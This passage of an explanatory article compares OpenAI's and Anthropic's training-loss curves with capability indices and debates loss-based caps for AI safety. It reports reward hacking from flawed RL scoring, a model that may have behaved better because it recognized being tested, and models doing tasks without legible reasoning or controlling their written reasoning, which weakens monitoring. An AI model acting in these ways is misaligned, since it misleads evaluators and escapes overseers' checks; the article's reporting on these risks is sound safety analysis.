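The change of tokenizer is a more serious problem. OpenAI used one vocabulary for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a larger one for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token contains more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 10 percent fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.81 per old token. Loss would then have fallen by about 0.1 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the tokenizer change would account for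 part of the apparent plateau.

That error would not produce the drop in 2026, which came almost two years after the switch. It would bring GPT-4.5 closer to what a scaling law predicts, since the model's loss in the old units would be about 0.79.

Ord also objected that the test text is computer code, and that companies now train their models on more code. A model can improve at predicting code without improving at anything else. Ivanov checked this on 19 open reasoning models by measuring the loss of their base models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text hardly affected how loss related to ECI. The test included only open models, and OpenAI's training mix could be different. Still, together with Anthropic's milder bend on different data, the result makes it unlikely that the 2026 drop is only an artifact.

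### Ability rose while loss stood still

The capabilities of OpenAI's models improved very rapidly while their loss stayed flat. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points on the index over eight months with no change in loss. Its internal models gained the same amount in three months, between August and November 2026, while loss fell by 0.013. Gains on the index therefore aren't proportional to drops in loss, but the fastest progress came when loss was also falling.

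METR's time horizon shows the same pattern as the index. It is the length of the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR had estimated that this length doubled every 7 months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat over the same period.

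The ECI covers a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI fits it to scores on 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models. Its scale has no natural unit, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same amount of progress as a rise from 170 to 180. A change in slope could come partly from how the index combines the benchmarks.

That makes it useful to compare several measures, and Epoch AI tried four. Progress on three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on these problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, the acceleration was real but concentrated in the kinds of work developers trained for.

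*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. The best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024 because OpenAI's models started improving faster and pulled ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Their initial pace had been slightly faster, so they caught up and took the lead.

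On this reading, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice. Many people attribute the first speedup to RL for reasoning and the second to AI coding agents. nostalgebraist suggests that the second could also be the effect of large-scale RL, which arrived a year later at Anthropic. This explanation is simpler than two separate causes with effects of the same size. However, METR had evidence from inside Anthropic that nobody else can see, and the public data are too sparse and noisy to show which explanation is right.

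The ECI has not accelerated in 2026 nearly as much as OpenAI's loss has. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Unlike loss, a benchmark score also depends on how much the finished model gains from writing thousands of tokens before it answers, so the two can change at different rates. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

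On the broad measures of capability, frontier models did not plateau at any point from 2023 to 2026. The November 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project based at Stanford University, nonetheless describes scaling as reaching its limits. OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 and the cost of GPT-4.5 fit that view, but the loss curves for 2026 don't.

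### Should companies limit loss?

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as part of a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic want to avoid having AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

Loss has advantages for this purpose because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before RL, during which a model may start to learn dangerous behavior. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would still apply if better algorithms reduced the compute needed for training. That matters because laws in California and New York define frontier models using a threshold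 of 10²⁶ FLOP, and by McCandlish's account most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it.

It is also hard to say what number a limit should use. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 13 points on OpenAI's chart show what past models could do at each level, but not what a model at 0.65 would be able to do.

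Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit, one of which is that it misses everything models learn through RL. A cap of 0.89 on OpenAI's loss scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Ivanov's work gives a rough estimate of how much loss misses. Among open reasoning models, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, while the best open models as a whole gained 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into RL and longer reasoning.

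Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. A developer might change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to harm the final product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the text, but it could be as capable as any other model. Understating a model's score on an index such as ECI is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor might catch the lie.

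The third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies to apply more RL to smaller base models. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in how one awards points can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers didn't want. As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan gives the results of an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior.

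| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger the model, the better it did. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model, while the argument is about giving a weaker base model more RL, so it doesn't quite test the argument.

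OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves developers less to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he expects monitoring models to improve too, and thinks unrestrained RL is the greater danger. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two risks.

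Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures of general capability after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them and test unreleased models. Anthropic is also considering a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it for research. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.
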